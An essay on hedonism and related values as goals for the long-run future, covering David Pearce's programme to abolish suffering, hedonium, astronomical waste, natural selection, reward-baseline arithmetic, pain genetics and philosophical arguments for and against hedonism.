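# Hedonism and other simple values as targets for the long-run future, and how they would fare under competition

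## What would it mean to aim the long-run future at pleasure?

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Philosophers have argued over it since Plato, mostly as a guide to how a person should live or what laws a government should pass. Since the 1990s, a few writers have considered it as a goal for the whole future of life, over billions of years and many galaxies. Some of them want to abolish suffering. Others have asked whether nearly all the matter we can reach should be used to produce bliss. Whether that would be a good use of the universe is an ethical question, but whether beings with such a goal would ever get to carry it out depends on who else is competing for the same resources. The theory of natural selection is more useful than ethics for studying that competition.

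### Hedonism and the two utilitarianisms

Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The pain of a dog bite may teach the victim to keep away from strange dogs, but a hedonist still counts the pain as bad, and the lesson as good only insofar as it prevents later pain. Friendship and knowledge are likewise good only for the pleasure they bring.

The claim that only pleasure is good is easily confused with the psychological claim that people only ever seek pleasure and avoid pain, but only the first bears on what the future should contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* quotes Jeremy Bentham asserting both in the opening sentences of his best-known book, where he says that pain and pleasure determine both what we ought to do and what we shall do. But the claims are independent. Someone who chases fame all her life and is miserable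 seems to be a counterexample to the psychological claim, but a hedonist about value can reply that she chose badly. Even if everyone did seek only pleasure, concluding that only pleasure is good would require the further premise that nothing has value except what people ultimately want, which many philosophers reject.

The valence of an experience is how good or bad it feels (philosophers also write "pleasantness" or "hedonic tone"). A toothache has negative valence, and a warm bath usually has positive valence. Bentham measured the value of a pleasure by its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind, and philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, the pleasure of a poem and the pleasure of a pub game have in common. Anyone who wanted to fill a galaxy with pleasure would need to resolve this dispute to know what to make.

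Hedonism by itself is only a view about what is good. Classical utilitarians add that we should maximise the total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it. Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, traces the idea mainly to remarks by Karl Popper, who later explained that he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy. Ord distinguishes four strengths of the view. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight. On the lexical threshold version, this holds only for suffering beyond some level. On the weak version, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

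Suppose an action causes 5 units of suffering and 10 of happiness. A classical utilitarian scores it at +5 and approves. A weak negative utilitarian who weighs suffering ten times as heavily gets 10 − 50 = −40 and forbids it. Ord opposes all four versions of negative utilitarianism, and doubts that the weak one has a common scale on which to do such sums. Simon Knutsson (2016) replied that Ord's essay is a poor guide to the view because it makes strong claims without directing readers to the published work that challenges them. Knutsson also defines the weak version more broadly, to include any view that gives suffering even slightly more weight.

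### Three futures under one name

People call at least three quite different futures hedonistic, and much confusion comes from arguing about one while picturing another.

In the mildest version, minds like ours feel no dread, agony, despair or other suffering, while their pleasures stay roughly as they are today. Almost all of ordinary life could survive this, including jobs, families, tastes and ambitions. Something would still have to serve the functions of pain, such as making us pull a hand off a hot stove. David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) sets out a programme for abolishing suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology, and his *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007) suggests keeping "functional analogues" of pain, anxiety and guilt, which would guide behaviour in the same way without feeling nasty. Machines might take over other unpleasant jobs. Jealousy could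 perhaps go altogether. Grief as we know it would not survive, and some people will think that a real loss.

Pearce wants more than the absence of pain. Each of us has a hedonic set point, a partly heritable level of mood to which we tend to return after good or bad events. He proposes raising it enormously, so that people live on gradients of bliss, guided by differences between more and less wonderful states, none of them unpleasant. Even the low points would be better than the best moments of a human life now. As a modest precedent, he points to the rare people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are exceedingly happy nearly all the time and still respond sensibly to what happens around them. People could also keep their existing preferences, such as preferring Mozart to Beethoven.

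It is harder to say how much of ordinary life would remain in such a future. People could still have projects, love, music, and things they like more than others, and they would probably still feel like the same people as before. But life would feel unrecognizably different, and Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, supposes that posthumans may find even our peak experiences dull. He would also like to rewrite many inherited preferences, such as the taste for dominance, though he treats this as optional.

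Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Carl Shulman coined the word in Reflective Disequilibrium's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), together with dolorium, its counterpart for pain. Pearce calls it "utilitronium", though according to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, some writers use that term more broadly for matter optimised for whatever they take to be the ultimate good. In *Science AMA series*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might make hedonium. To save resources, the AI would leave out any faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, perception and language. It might simulate the remaining circuitry coarsely, replace repeated computations with stored answers, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

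A future optimised for pleasure would contain nothing we would recognise as a life, including human life, since a human brain is an inefficient way to make pleasure. The main uncertainty is how much of a mind pleasure needs. If pleasure requires some memory and some sense of being a continuing self, then even the most efficient hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) would look more like a creature and less like a substance.

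Pearce attributes much of the usual recoil from hedonium to attachment to the self, and observes that people rarely complain of losing their sense of identity during an orgasm or wish it were shorter. This is a fair point about short episodes, but it is less clear that it applies to a permanent state, since nobody would emerge from it to be glad of the experience.

People often treat wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure cut off from what pleasure normally tracks, as representative of all these futures. The familiar image is a rat with an electrode in its brain, pressing a lever for days instead of seeking food, sleep or sex. A wirehead is an ordinary animal that feels something like the uniform bliss of hedonium. Pearce complains that people mistake wireheading for his whole programme because it is the easiest option to picture. He objects to it on practical grounds, since intelligent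 behaviour depends on information about the world, and a signal that is always at maximum carries none.

Negative and classical utilitarianism imply different end states. On Pearce's account, a negative utilitarian has no duties left once nothing suffers. A classical utilitarian seems to have to go on to convert everything within reach, including people and animals, into whatever produces the most pleasure, and to send out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light to convert the rest. Pearce therefore suggests that classical utilitarianism may be the greater threat to intelligent life, contrary to the usual view. He is not neutral, since Ord classifies him as a lexical threshold negative utilitarian. But a duty to maximise total pleasure implies a duty to use the most efficient method, unless some further premise blocks the inference.

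### Why scale matters

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) gives the standard estimate of what is at stake. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom took from the engineering literature a figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a planet-sized computer powered by one star, and estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. That allows 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people would be conscious, his lower bound assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which still means more than ten trillion fewer lives per second of delay.

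Bostrom concluded that hurrying matters less than reducing existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of some permanent and drastic loss of potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays we could plausibly affect last years or decades, so losing the future outright is vastly worse than reaching it late. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, because one per cent of a billion years is ten million. The same conclusion follows for a non-hedonist who values friendship, character or beauty, so long as a significant part of that value adds up across people and does not shrink much just because it lies in the future. For a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, the answer is more mixed and speed matters more, because people alive today have to survive long enough to benefit.

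EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now use the phrase mostly for the value lost if expansion fails or goes wrong, and less often for the value lost through delay. Expansion that goes wrong is the case that matters for hedonism, because a civilisation could settle every star and use the energy for something a hedonist considers worthless.

By Bostrom's figures, one part in 10²⁸ of the supercluster's computing power could run ten billion minds, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who could shift the eventual use of that fraction of resources from processes that feel nothing to happy minds would therefore add more minds than there are people now. On the biological estimate, the fraction is one part in ten trillion, which is a single star. Shulman argued that hedonium would yield far more pleasure per unit of energy than brains that evolved for other purposes,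 so if a civilisation used any appreciable share of a galaxy for it, all human and animal life on Earth would make a negligible difference to the total. The same goes for dolorium and pain, though it is disputed whether intense pain would take as much energy to produce as intense pleasure.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* suggests a compromise in which the accessible universe is turned into hedonium, except for the Milky Way, which humans and other animals would keep. The sacrifice is tiny as a proportion, since a hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the standard of classical utilitarianism, that loss would dwarf every wrong ever done on Earth. Häggström admits to sharing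 the preference for keeping the galaxy, but the reply seems right. If only total pleasure matters, having created a lot of it elsewhere is no reason to create less here, so anyone who wants to keep the galaxy has to care about something besides the total.

### How selection works

Competition among the users of those resources, rather than arguments about their best use, may decide how they are actually used. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. While all three hold, the population changes, even when nothing is scarce. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, the one that divides faster will still make up an ever larger share.

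Lewontin describes an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who grew RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. In the presence of a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant doubled every 2.0. If the two start in equal numbers with plenty of ingredients, after 41 minutes the original has doubled ten times and the mutant about twenty, so the mutant outnumbers the original by more than a thousand to one. Without the hindering substance, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. A variant's advantage depends on its surroundings and can disappear when they change.

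The three conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin allowed for cultural inheritance. Firms differ in their routines, and profitable firms expand and are imitated by others. Cultures pass customs to children and converts. Minds that run as software would fit the conditions more closely than firms or cultures do, because copying such a mind copies its values along with its skills, and a mind that wants many copies of itself and can pay for them will tend to have many. Applying the conditions to firms and cultures calls for some care, because Lewontin remarked in 1970 that biologists had almost no direct evidence for selection on units other than the individual organism, and because a firm can change its routines during its lifetime in a way that a bacterium cannot change its genes.

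Selection can also work in opposite directions at different levels. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle inside the cell tends to crowd out the normal kind, yet a mould left with only the mutant particle dies. What wins therefore depends on whether particles or moulds are competing, and the same holds for people and the societies they live in.

### Three separate questions

We can ask whether pleasure is a good target for the future, whether those who aim at it would survive competition with those who don't, and whether an undirected process, such as evolution or a market, would reach it anyway. People who answer yes to one of these questions often assume that the answer to the others is also yes.

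Imagine a remote settlement in which half the people wire themselves up for lifelong bliss and the other half carry on farming. Suppose hedonism is true and the wireheads have the best lives anyone has ever had. They still "don't want to raise baby wireheads", as HedWeb puts it, so in a century everyone in the settlement will be descended from the farmers, and the truth of hedonism does nothing to slow this. Those descendants could be more or less happy than the first farmers. If cheerful farmers work harder and raise more children, and cheerfulness runs in families, people may become happier for generations without anyone aiming at it. If anxious farmers do better, people will become less happy. Even a rise in happiness would not be evidence that pleasure is all that makes a life good.

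## What do the advocates of abolishing suffering propose, and could such minds work?

Wireheads die out because they feel the same whatever happens around them. Most people who campaign to abolish suffering instead want people to be far happier than anyone alive today and still notice when something goes wrong. Whether such people could exist depends on what pain does for us and whether something pleasant could do it instead.

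### Pearce's programme

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce started from the mesolimbic dopamine system, the reward circuitry that runs from the midbrain to areas that govern motivation and emotion. By his count it has only thirty or forty thousand neurons at its source, and negative feedback limits their activity. He proposed growing more of these neurons and weakening the feedback, with a hundredfold rise in our capacity for well-being as a modest first step. Until gene therapy could do this, people would take mood-lifting drugs that are hard to binge on because they take weeks to work. Later generations would inherit the change and need no drugs.

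The programme covers every animal that can suffer. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay he first posted in 1999, Pearce imagines that the world's last unpleasant experience might be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate. In a 2025 interview, he added gene drives to the methods he proposes. These are engineered stretches of DNA that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, so they can spread a trait through a wild population even when the trait is a handicap. He also guessed that suffering will last at least several more centuries.

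Some of the neuroscience of 1995 now looks wrong. Many researchers now think that dopamine drives wanting more than liking, and that the brain's opioid signals contribute more to pleasure itself. Pearce accepts much of this, and says in an interview, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal 2025), that the brain's so-called pleasure centres are probably better described as desire centres. This matters for the original plan because someone with a hundred times as many dopamine neurons might crave things a hundred times as much but enjoy them no more than we do.

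The goal has changed less than the method. Pearce illustrated the goal for Raal with deliberately rough numbers. If human experience now runs from −10 to +10, a redesigned person's might run from +70 to +100. Burning her hand might take her down to +70, and she would pull it away because +95 would feel better.

In *The Reproductive Revolution* (BLTC 2008), the text of a talk in Zagreb, he suggests a second design, which he calls the cyborg solution. Implants and tiny robots could detect harm and respond to it without feeling anything, leaving the person free to enjoy maximum bliss all the time. He thinks a classical utilitarian would seem obliged to adopt this eventually. The 1995 manifesto also describes a halfway design, in which the nerves that now report injury connect to cells that produce slightly less pleasure than their neighbours. A child wired like this would learn to avoid fire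 by seeking more pleasure.

Pearce doesn't recommend uniform bliss, but he doesn't think it would be wrong either. In 1995 he called it a legitimate lifestyle choice for those who wanted it. In a 2007 talk on HedWeb, he argued that, as a matter of prudence, we should keep gradients of bliss so that we stay intelligent at least until we understand what we are doing. He can accept the delay because he is a negative utilitarian, whose priority is to end suffering rather than to maximize bliss.

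Pearce, a negative utilitarian, wants superhuman bliss because he counts boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life could have been better as suffering. He thinks a life has to be extraordinarily good before none of these can arise. Despite his objections to hedonium, he told Raal that he would prefer a universe of it to a lifeless one. This is consistent with lexical negative utilitarianism, a label he accepts, since neither universe contains suffering and happiness can then break the tie. He also suggested a compromise much like Bostrom's, in which a civilisation living on gradients of bliss is surrounded by vast expanses of hedonium.

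### A cycle of pleasures

In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson (2016) uses "wirehead" to mean anyone who has rebuilt their reward system to be happy all the time, and asks how someone could do this without going insane. He distinguishes the fast euphoria of stimulants, exercise and anticipation from the slow euphoria of opioids, massage and hugs, and from the spiritual euphoria that people seek through prayer, philosophy or psychedelics.

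People who pursue only one of these tend to fare badly. Drugs bring tolerance and then withdrawal. Electrodes seem to avoid both, but fast euphoria is also dangerous because it reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. People on methamphetamine will repeat a single pleasant task for tens of hours. Gómez-Emilsson thinks the drug also shrinks their sense of who they are to the next few hours, so that they see no reason to save for retirement.

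His remedy is to rewire the brain so that each euphoric state reduces its own appeal and makes the next one easier to reach. His two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, wake up full of zest and work hard. In the afternoon they become wildly creative, and at night they relax deeply, which restores their capacity for zest by morning. They never feel bad and never want to stay in one state for too long.

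The cycle would stop people getting stuck, but it runs on an internal timetable, and accidents can happen at any point in it. Gómez-Emilsson's seven traits of a good wirehead include a good enough mental model of the physical and social world. But he does not explain why a person deep in the evening's relaxation would care about smoke in the kitchen. To make that person care, he still needs something like Pearce's gradients, so that smoke makes the evening noticeably less wonderful.

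*Wireheading Done Right* also reports data on how long good moods last. Gómez-Emilsson studied hundreds of thousands of users of a social network who recorded their moods by choosing from 176 emotions. Those who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" kept feeling good for unexpectedly long, and they often gave religious or spiritual reasons. Perhaps people return to their hedonic set point more slowly after some pleasures than after others. But people who describe themselves as blessed may already have higher set points, and the mood updates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

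### Would a mind without pain look after itself?

One worry is that blissful people would starve, or bleed to death without minding. Pearce replies that only certain types of pleasure cause self-neglect, whatever their intensity. He says that laboratory animals with unlimited cocaine do little except take it and die within a month, whereas animals with unlimited heroin still find time to eat and sleep. Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise's 1985 study of rats found a real contrast, but a weaker one than he suggests. Within thirty days, 90 per cent of the cocaine group had died, and so had 36 per cent of the heroin group.

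His better argument is about information. To act sensibly, a creature has to register that one situation is better or worse than another, and it can do this anywhere on the scale. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with agents guided by numerical rewards, allows us to state this exactly. Suppose an agent receives a reward r at each step of a task that never ends, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is the expected total:

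V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Adding a constant k to every reward raises a policy's value by k + γk + γ²k + …, which sums to k/(1 − γ). This sum is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. If k is 10 and γ is 0.9, each policy gains 10/0.1 = 100.

Suppose an agent has its hand on a stove. Each step of burning gives a reward of −10, every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent pulls away after one step, the total is −10. If it never pulls away, the total is −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100, so pulling away is better by 90. Adding 80 to every reward makes burning worth +70 and ordinary life +80. The totals become 790 and 700, and pulling away is still better by 90. Pearce's own scale also widens the gaps between rewards, since multiplying by 1.5 and adding 85 turns −10 into +70 and +10 into +100. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't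 change the ranking either.

Moving experience from a scale of −1 to 1 up to a scale of 0 to 2 would not make self-harm more attractive. In *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* (telotortium 2020), a Hacker News discussion, one reader asks why experience couldn't be shifted this way, and suggests that people would then burn themselves over and over to enjoy the relief. Suppose a burn gives −1 on the old scale, the relief that follows gives +1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the old scale, the burn and relief together are worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, against 0 for doing nothing. On the new scale they are worth 0 + 1.8 = 1.8, against 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Burning yourself is worse by 0.1 on both scales. If the relief were big enough to make the burn worthwhile on the new scale, it would be worthwhile on the old one too, and another reader observes that some people already harm themselves for the relief.

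The proof fails if the agent can end the task. If it receives nothing after stopping, adding a positive constant k to each reward raises the total for a task of T steps by k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This increase is larger for longer tasks, so the change favours whatever keeps the task going. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that gets −1 per step would rather leave at once, for a total of 0, than stay for ever, for a total of −10. If 10 is added to each reward, staying totals 90, so the agent never leaves.

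For an animal, the task ends with death, so raising the baseline should make it guard its life more carefully, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. Suppose an agent has 10 steps left to live, each worth 1, for a total of 10. An operation would double the value of each step but has a 40 per cent chance of killing the agent. The operation is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the agent accepts it. If every step of life were worth 10 more, ordinary life would be worth 110 and the operation only 0.6 × 120 = 72, so the agent would refuse. Pearce says that very happy people have a fierce will to survive, which fits this result, but also that they take on daunting challenges against the odds, which fits less well. If blissful people cared only about their own future experience, few might volunteer for dangerous work such as firefighting.

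Raising every reward is harmless only for an agent that already knows what its options are worth, because it can stop one that is still learning from exploring. For example, an agent might start by expecting 0 from everything and always repeat the best thing it has tried so far. If all rewards lie between +70 and +100 and its first attempt brings +72, it will never try anything else. On our scale, a bad first result would fall below 0, so the agent would try something else. A designer can fix this by giving the agent high expectations to start with.

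We can't infer from this arithmetic how +70 would feel. A reader in the same discussion argues that a creature whose experience ran from 0 to 2, with 1 as normal, would feel just as we do, because whatever is normal becomes routine. If so, Pearce's redesigned people would gain nothing from the change. Pearce replies that some people are in pain or depressed all their lives, and that it would be absurd to tell them they aren't suffering because they have no happiness to compare it with. That seems right, and it suggests that how good an experience feels does not depend entirely on what we are used to.

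### Why pain has to compel

Some people are born unable to feel pain. James Cox and colleagues (2006) traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to SCN9A, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. The six people they examined could feel touch, warmth and pressure, but had never felt pain anywhere. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had suffered fractures or bone infections. The researchers first heard of the condition through a local boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals for street audiences. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

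These cases show how dangerous it is to switch off pain without replacing it. They don't test gradients of bliss, because these children had no replacement signal to warn them that anything was wrong. People who got the information without the pain are a closer test. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated patients with leprosy, a disease that destroys the nerves, built them a warning system with pressure sensors in gloves and shoes. Lights and beeps did little good, because patients ignored them when they had something to do. When Brand then tried electric shocks, patients would switch off the shock, finish what they were doing, and switch it on again.

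Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* proposes that pain stands in for death, which is a reliable but slow test of how well an animal has behaved. Death gives almost no information about which action was the mistake, much as a firm's owner can learn almost nothing from bankruptcy about which of a million decisions was wrong. Animals have therefore evolved faster ways of learning, but these can go wrong, and an animal that learns and plans may come to want things that will kill it. Branwen argues that pain can substitute for the slower test only if the animal's planning cannot easily overrule it.

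Supporters of gradients therefore need a signal that people can't or won't ignore, even in the middle of something delightful. A fall from +100 to +70 is larger than our own fall from 0 to −10, and only the size of the difference matters to the agents described in the previous section. But a person at +70 is still enjoying herself, and when we enjoy something we are usually somewhat inclined to continue. Agony makes us urgently want it to stop. The question is whether that urgency depends on how far we have fallen or on being below zero.

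The evidence on whether differences in pleasure could replace pain is mixed. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, which suggests that brains learn from differences rather than absolute levels. People also act on differences in pleasure every day, such as when they choose the tastier dish or settle into a more comfortable position in a warm bed. However, none of these cases is an emergency, which is when pain is most useful, and no one has seen whether a drop in pleasure could replace it then.

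The cyborg solution faces a worse version of Brand's problem, because someone in ecstasy would be even more likely to ignore a warning device than his patients were. A device that takes over and moves the hand would work, but its owner would no longer be in full control of her body. Pearce also has to assume that a machine can avoid harm flexibly without suffering. Existing robots make this plausible for simple hazards, but he concedes that the plan fails if a system has to feel suffering in order to avoid harm.

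### What the genes can do

The nearest thing to a living example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. When she was in her sixties, her doctors noticed that she needed almost no pain relief for a hand operation that is normally very painful. Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) found that she lacks a piece of DNA in a region now called FAAH-OUT. It lies beside the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also carries a common variant that weakens the enzyme, and has unusually high levels of anandamide in her blood. She had the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

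The Far Out Initiative hopes to copy her mutation in animals, and *Profile*, an Astral Codex Ten article about the group, says that she "just doesn't suffer". A questionnaire can't establish that, but she has had a career and raised children, so a life with very little pain or worry can go well. It also has drawbacks. She is forgetful, and she has often burned or cut herself without noticing, sometimes until she smelled her own skin. We can't judge the mutation's risks from one healthy woman, because doctors were unlikely to discover a carrier who had died in childhood from an unnoticed injury. Pearce wants researchers to study people like her systematically to look for less obvious problems.

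Copying her may also be harder than it looks. Pfizer developed a drug that blocks FAAH, and Huggins and colleagues (2012) gave it to people with arthritis of the knee. It shut down the enzyme almost completely but relieved pain no better than a placebo. Perhaps the change has to be present from birth, or perhaps her mutation does something else as well. Cameron's condition also differs from the gradients of bliss that Pearce proposes. She feels very little pain, whereas he wants people to have a pleasant signal that serves the same function as pain. The arithmetic shows that this idea is coherent, but nobody has ever lived that way.

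In 2008, Pearce's favourite example for mood was 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that affects how much serotonin transporter the body makes. He told his audience in Zagreb that people with two short copies had an 80 per cent chance of becoming depressed after three or more bad events in five years, compared with 30 per cent for people with the long version, and asked which version they would choose for a child. The choice looked easy at the time, and he drew on cases like this to predict that parents would select for happiness. The gene had become famous in 2003, when Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 847 young New Zealanders.

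Larger studies did not confirm this. Neil Risch and colleagues (2009) pooled fourteen studies with 14,250 participants and found that stressful events raised the risk of depression, but that the short version made no difference, alone or combined with stress. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) examined eighteen of the most studied "depression genes", including this one, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. A parent who had followed Pearce's advice on 5-HTTLPR would almost certainly not have helped the child.

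Twin studies show that mood is partly heritable, but the common differences seem to come from a great many variants with tiny effects. Raising the hedonic set point therefore requires either changing many of these variants at once or finding rare mutations with much larger effects. Pearce told Raal that altering even a handful of genes could greatly reduce the world's misery. SCN9A makes that believable for physical pain, but his best example for mood is Cameron, and whatever made her so cheerful may also be what lets her burn her arm on the oven without noticing.

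## Is pleasure the only thing good in itself?

If geneticists could give everyone Jo Cameron's cheerfulness without her burns, almost anybody could welcome it, hedonist or not. Hedonists also think we would lose nothing if the pleasure we get from friendship, work and knowledge came from somewhere else. Most people find this hard to believe, as some of hedonism's best defenders admit. But these defenders argue that our convictions about friendship and freedom are poor evidence of what is good, and that the experience of pleasure is much better evidence.

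### Goodness as a feeling

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we observe goodness directly whenever we feel pleasure. Her first premise is that all pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and all unpleasant ones share its opposite. She imagines a scientist making an inventory of the qualities of human experience. Colours, sounds and smells are easy to record, but the scientist can describe two other qualities only by calling one "good" and the other "bad". Her second premise is that our concepts of good and bad come from feeling these qualities. Someone who had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still pursue some things and avoid others, but would not understand what it means for something to be worth pursuing for its own sake. Rawlette concludes that being good in itself just means having this felt quality.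 If so, nothing that lacks the quality can be good in itself, and one state of affairs is better than another if it contains a greater balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.

Some scientific evidence supports the first premise. Some patients on morphine still feel the sensations of an injury but no longer find them bad, which suggests that the badness of pain is separate from the sensation. Morphine also calms animals that are distressed at being alone, so loneliness and physical pain may feel bad in a similar way. Michel Cabanac and others found that people can rate very different pleasures and discomforts on one scale, and that their later choices tend to have the highest total rating.

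The philosopher Sharon Street has another explanation. She thinks pain is a sensation that we unreflectively take as a reason to make it stop, and that its badness depends on this attitude, which the morphine may remove. Rawlette replies that newborn babies feel pain without being able to form plans, and that people sometimes pull away from an injury by reflex without feeling pain. These cases rule out plans and reflexes as the source of pain's badness, but a baby could want a sensation to stop without having a plan.

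Even committed hedonists are unsure what pleasure is. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that pleasures may share a common feeling, which they had previously denied. Either view raises a problem for hedonism that they leave open. If pleasure is a single feeling, as sweetness is a single taste, they would need to explain why this feeling alone has value, and why it would be good for someone who didn't want it. If pleasure is instead whatever feeling we want for its own sake, its value seems to depend on our wanting it.

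Rawlette's definition also faces an objection from G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that however we describe a thing, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so no such description can be what "good" means. If "good" meant "pleasant", for example, asking whether pleasure is good would make no more sense than asking whether pleasure is pleasant. Rawlette answers that the question seems open only because "good" has several senses. She says a torturer's pleasure is bad all things considered, because a taste for torture does so much harm, but she accepts that the pleasure itself is as good as an equal pleasure taken in nursing an injured bird. She thinks that once we specify that we mean good in itself, it makes no sense to call a pleasant feeling bad in every way.

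That may be right about pleasure, but Rawlette's definition also has to rule out anything else being good in itself. If "good in itself" meant "pleasant", then "knowledge is good in itself, even when nobody enjoys it" would be as incoherent as "some bachelors are married". Yet even people who think the claim about knowledge is false understand it. She needs to explain why so many competent speakers don't notice a contradiction, and her account of how we acquire the concept doesn't explain that by itself.

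### An argument from moral disagreement

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, agrees that hedonism is counterintuitive. He argues that we should stop trusting moral intuitions altogether. His argument, slightly compressed, runs as follows:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
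3. When error about a subject is widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. Introspection, in the sense of attending to what an experience is like, is a reliable process, and it leads us to believe that pleasure is good.
5. No other source of moral belief is reliable.

We should therefore keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from it, and give up the rest of morality.

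For the second premise, Sinhababu points to the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats the killings as a minor event in a happy ending, and nobody in the poem thinks them worth avenging. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he adds that the Old Testament commands genocide and that many later societies committed it proudly. Some such disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts, but Sinhababu thinks that people's moral views often shape their factual beliefs. People who already think men should rule over women, for example, readily believe that women are less rational.

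To support the fourth premise, Sinhababu compares pleasure with other experiences. When we attend to the experience of seeing a lemon, we notice that it is bright, and when we attend to a pleasure, we notice that it is good. He argues that since introspection is reliable about brightness, we should expect it to be reliable about goodness too. Similarly, Galileo could trust what he saw of Jupiter's moons through his telescope because it worked on distant things on Earth. When Sinhababu occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something delicious and is convinced again.

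The argument shows at most that we have no reliable evidence of other goods, not that there are none. Sinhababu recognized this in the earlier paper, where he asked readers to doubt other moral claims rather than reject them. In the later essay, he concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing" and appeals to simplicity to go further. Scientists concluded that water is H₂O without testing all the water in the world, he argues, so ethicists might likewise conclude that goodness is pleasure. But chemists could have found a sample of water made of something else, whereas introspection could never find a good outside experience, because it only produces beliefs about experience. Its failure to find one is therefore not evidence that none exists.

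His own argument may also fail his standard of evidence. Philosophers disagree about knowledge and reliability almost as persistently as people disagree about morality. If widespread disagreement disqualifies a way of forming beliefs, it may disqualify the reasoning behind the third premise. The argument is strongest as a warning against confidence, since our ancestors were sure of many moral claims that now horrify us. It should make us less certain that friendship is good in itself, but it gives us little reason to think it isn't.

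### Feeling good and being good

In *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith grants that we have unusually direct knowledge of our own pleasure, but denies that this gives hedonists any advantage. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can agree that pleasure feels good, because that only describes an experience. The nihilist rejects the further claim that we have reason to promote pleasure. Introspection supports the first claim, but hedonists still need an argument for the second.

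The kind of argument hedonists need depends on what goodness is. Some philosophers think it is something over and above the natural world, with no effect on what anyone feels or believes. If they are right, we would have the same moral beliefs even if eating bricks were good and pleasure were not, so attending to pleasure can't reveal whether it is good. Others think goodness is an ordinary feature of the world. We then need to work out which feature the word refers to, and how pleasure feels doesn't settle that. Rawlette offers an argument based on a theory of how we acquire the concept of goodness, but we can't check that theory by introspection alone.

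Carlsmith illustrates this with Phoebe, a physicist who loves her family and has signed a statement forbidding anyone to put her in an experience machine without her consent. The machine gives people pleasant but illusory experiences. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one and leaves a non-conscious android in her place. Her family never notice. Phoebe now enjoys life somewhat more, but she is wrong about nearly everything, including physics. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and is convinced that Allan has wronged her, however much pleasure she gains. Hedonists can explain why a society is happier if people respect one another's refusals. But Wendell is also convinced that the pleasure of his hot bath is good, and he can ask why he should keep that conviction and give up the one about Phoebe. Hedonists could reply that he directly experiences the pleasantness of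 the bath, but that answers him only if he already accepts that pleasantness is the only kind of goodness.

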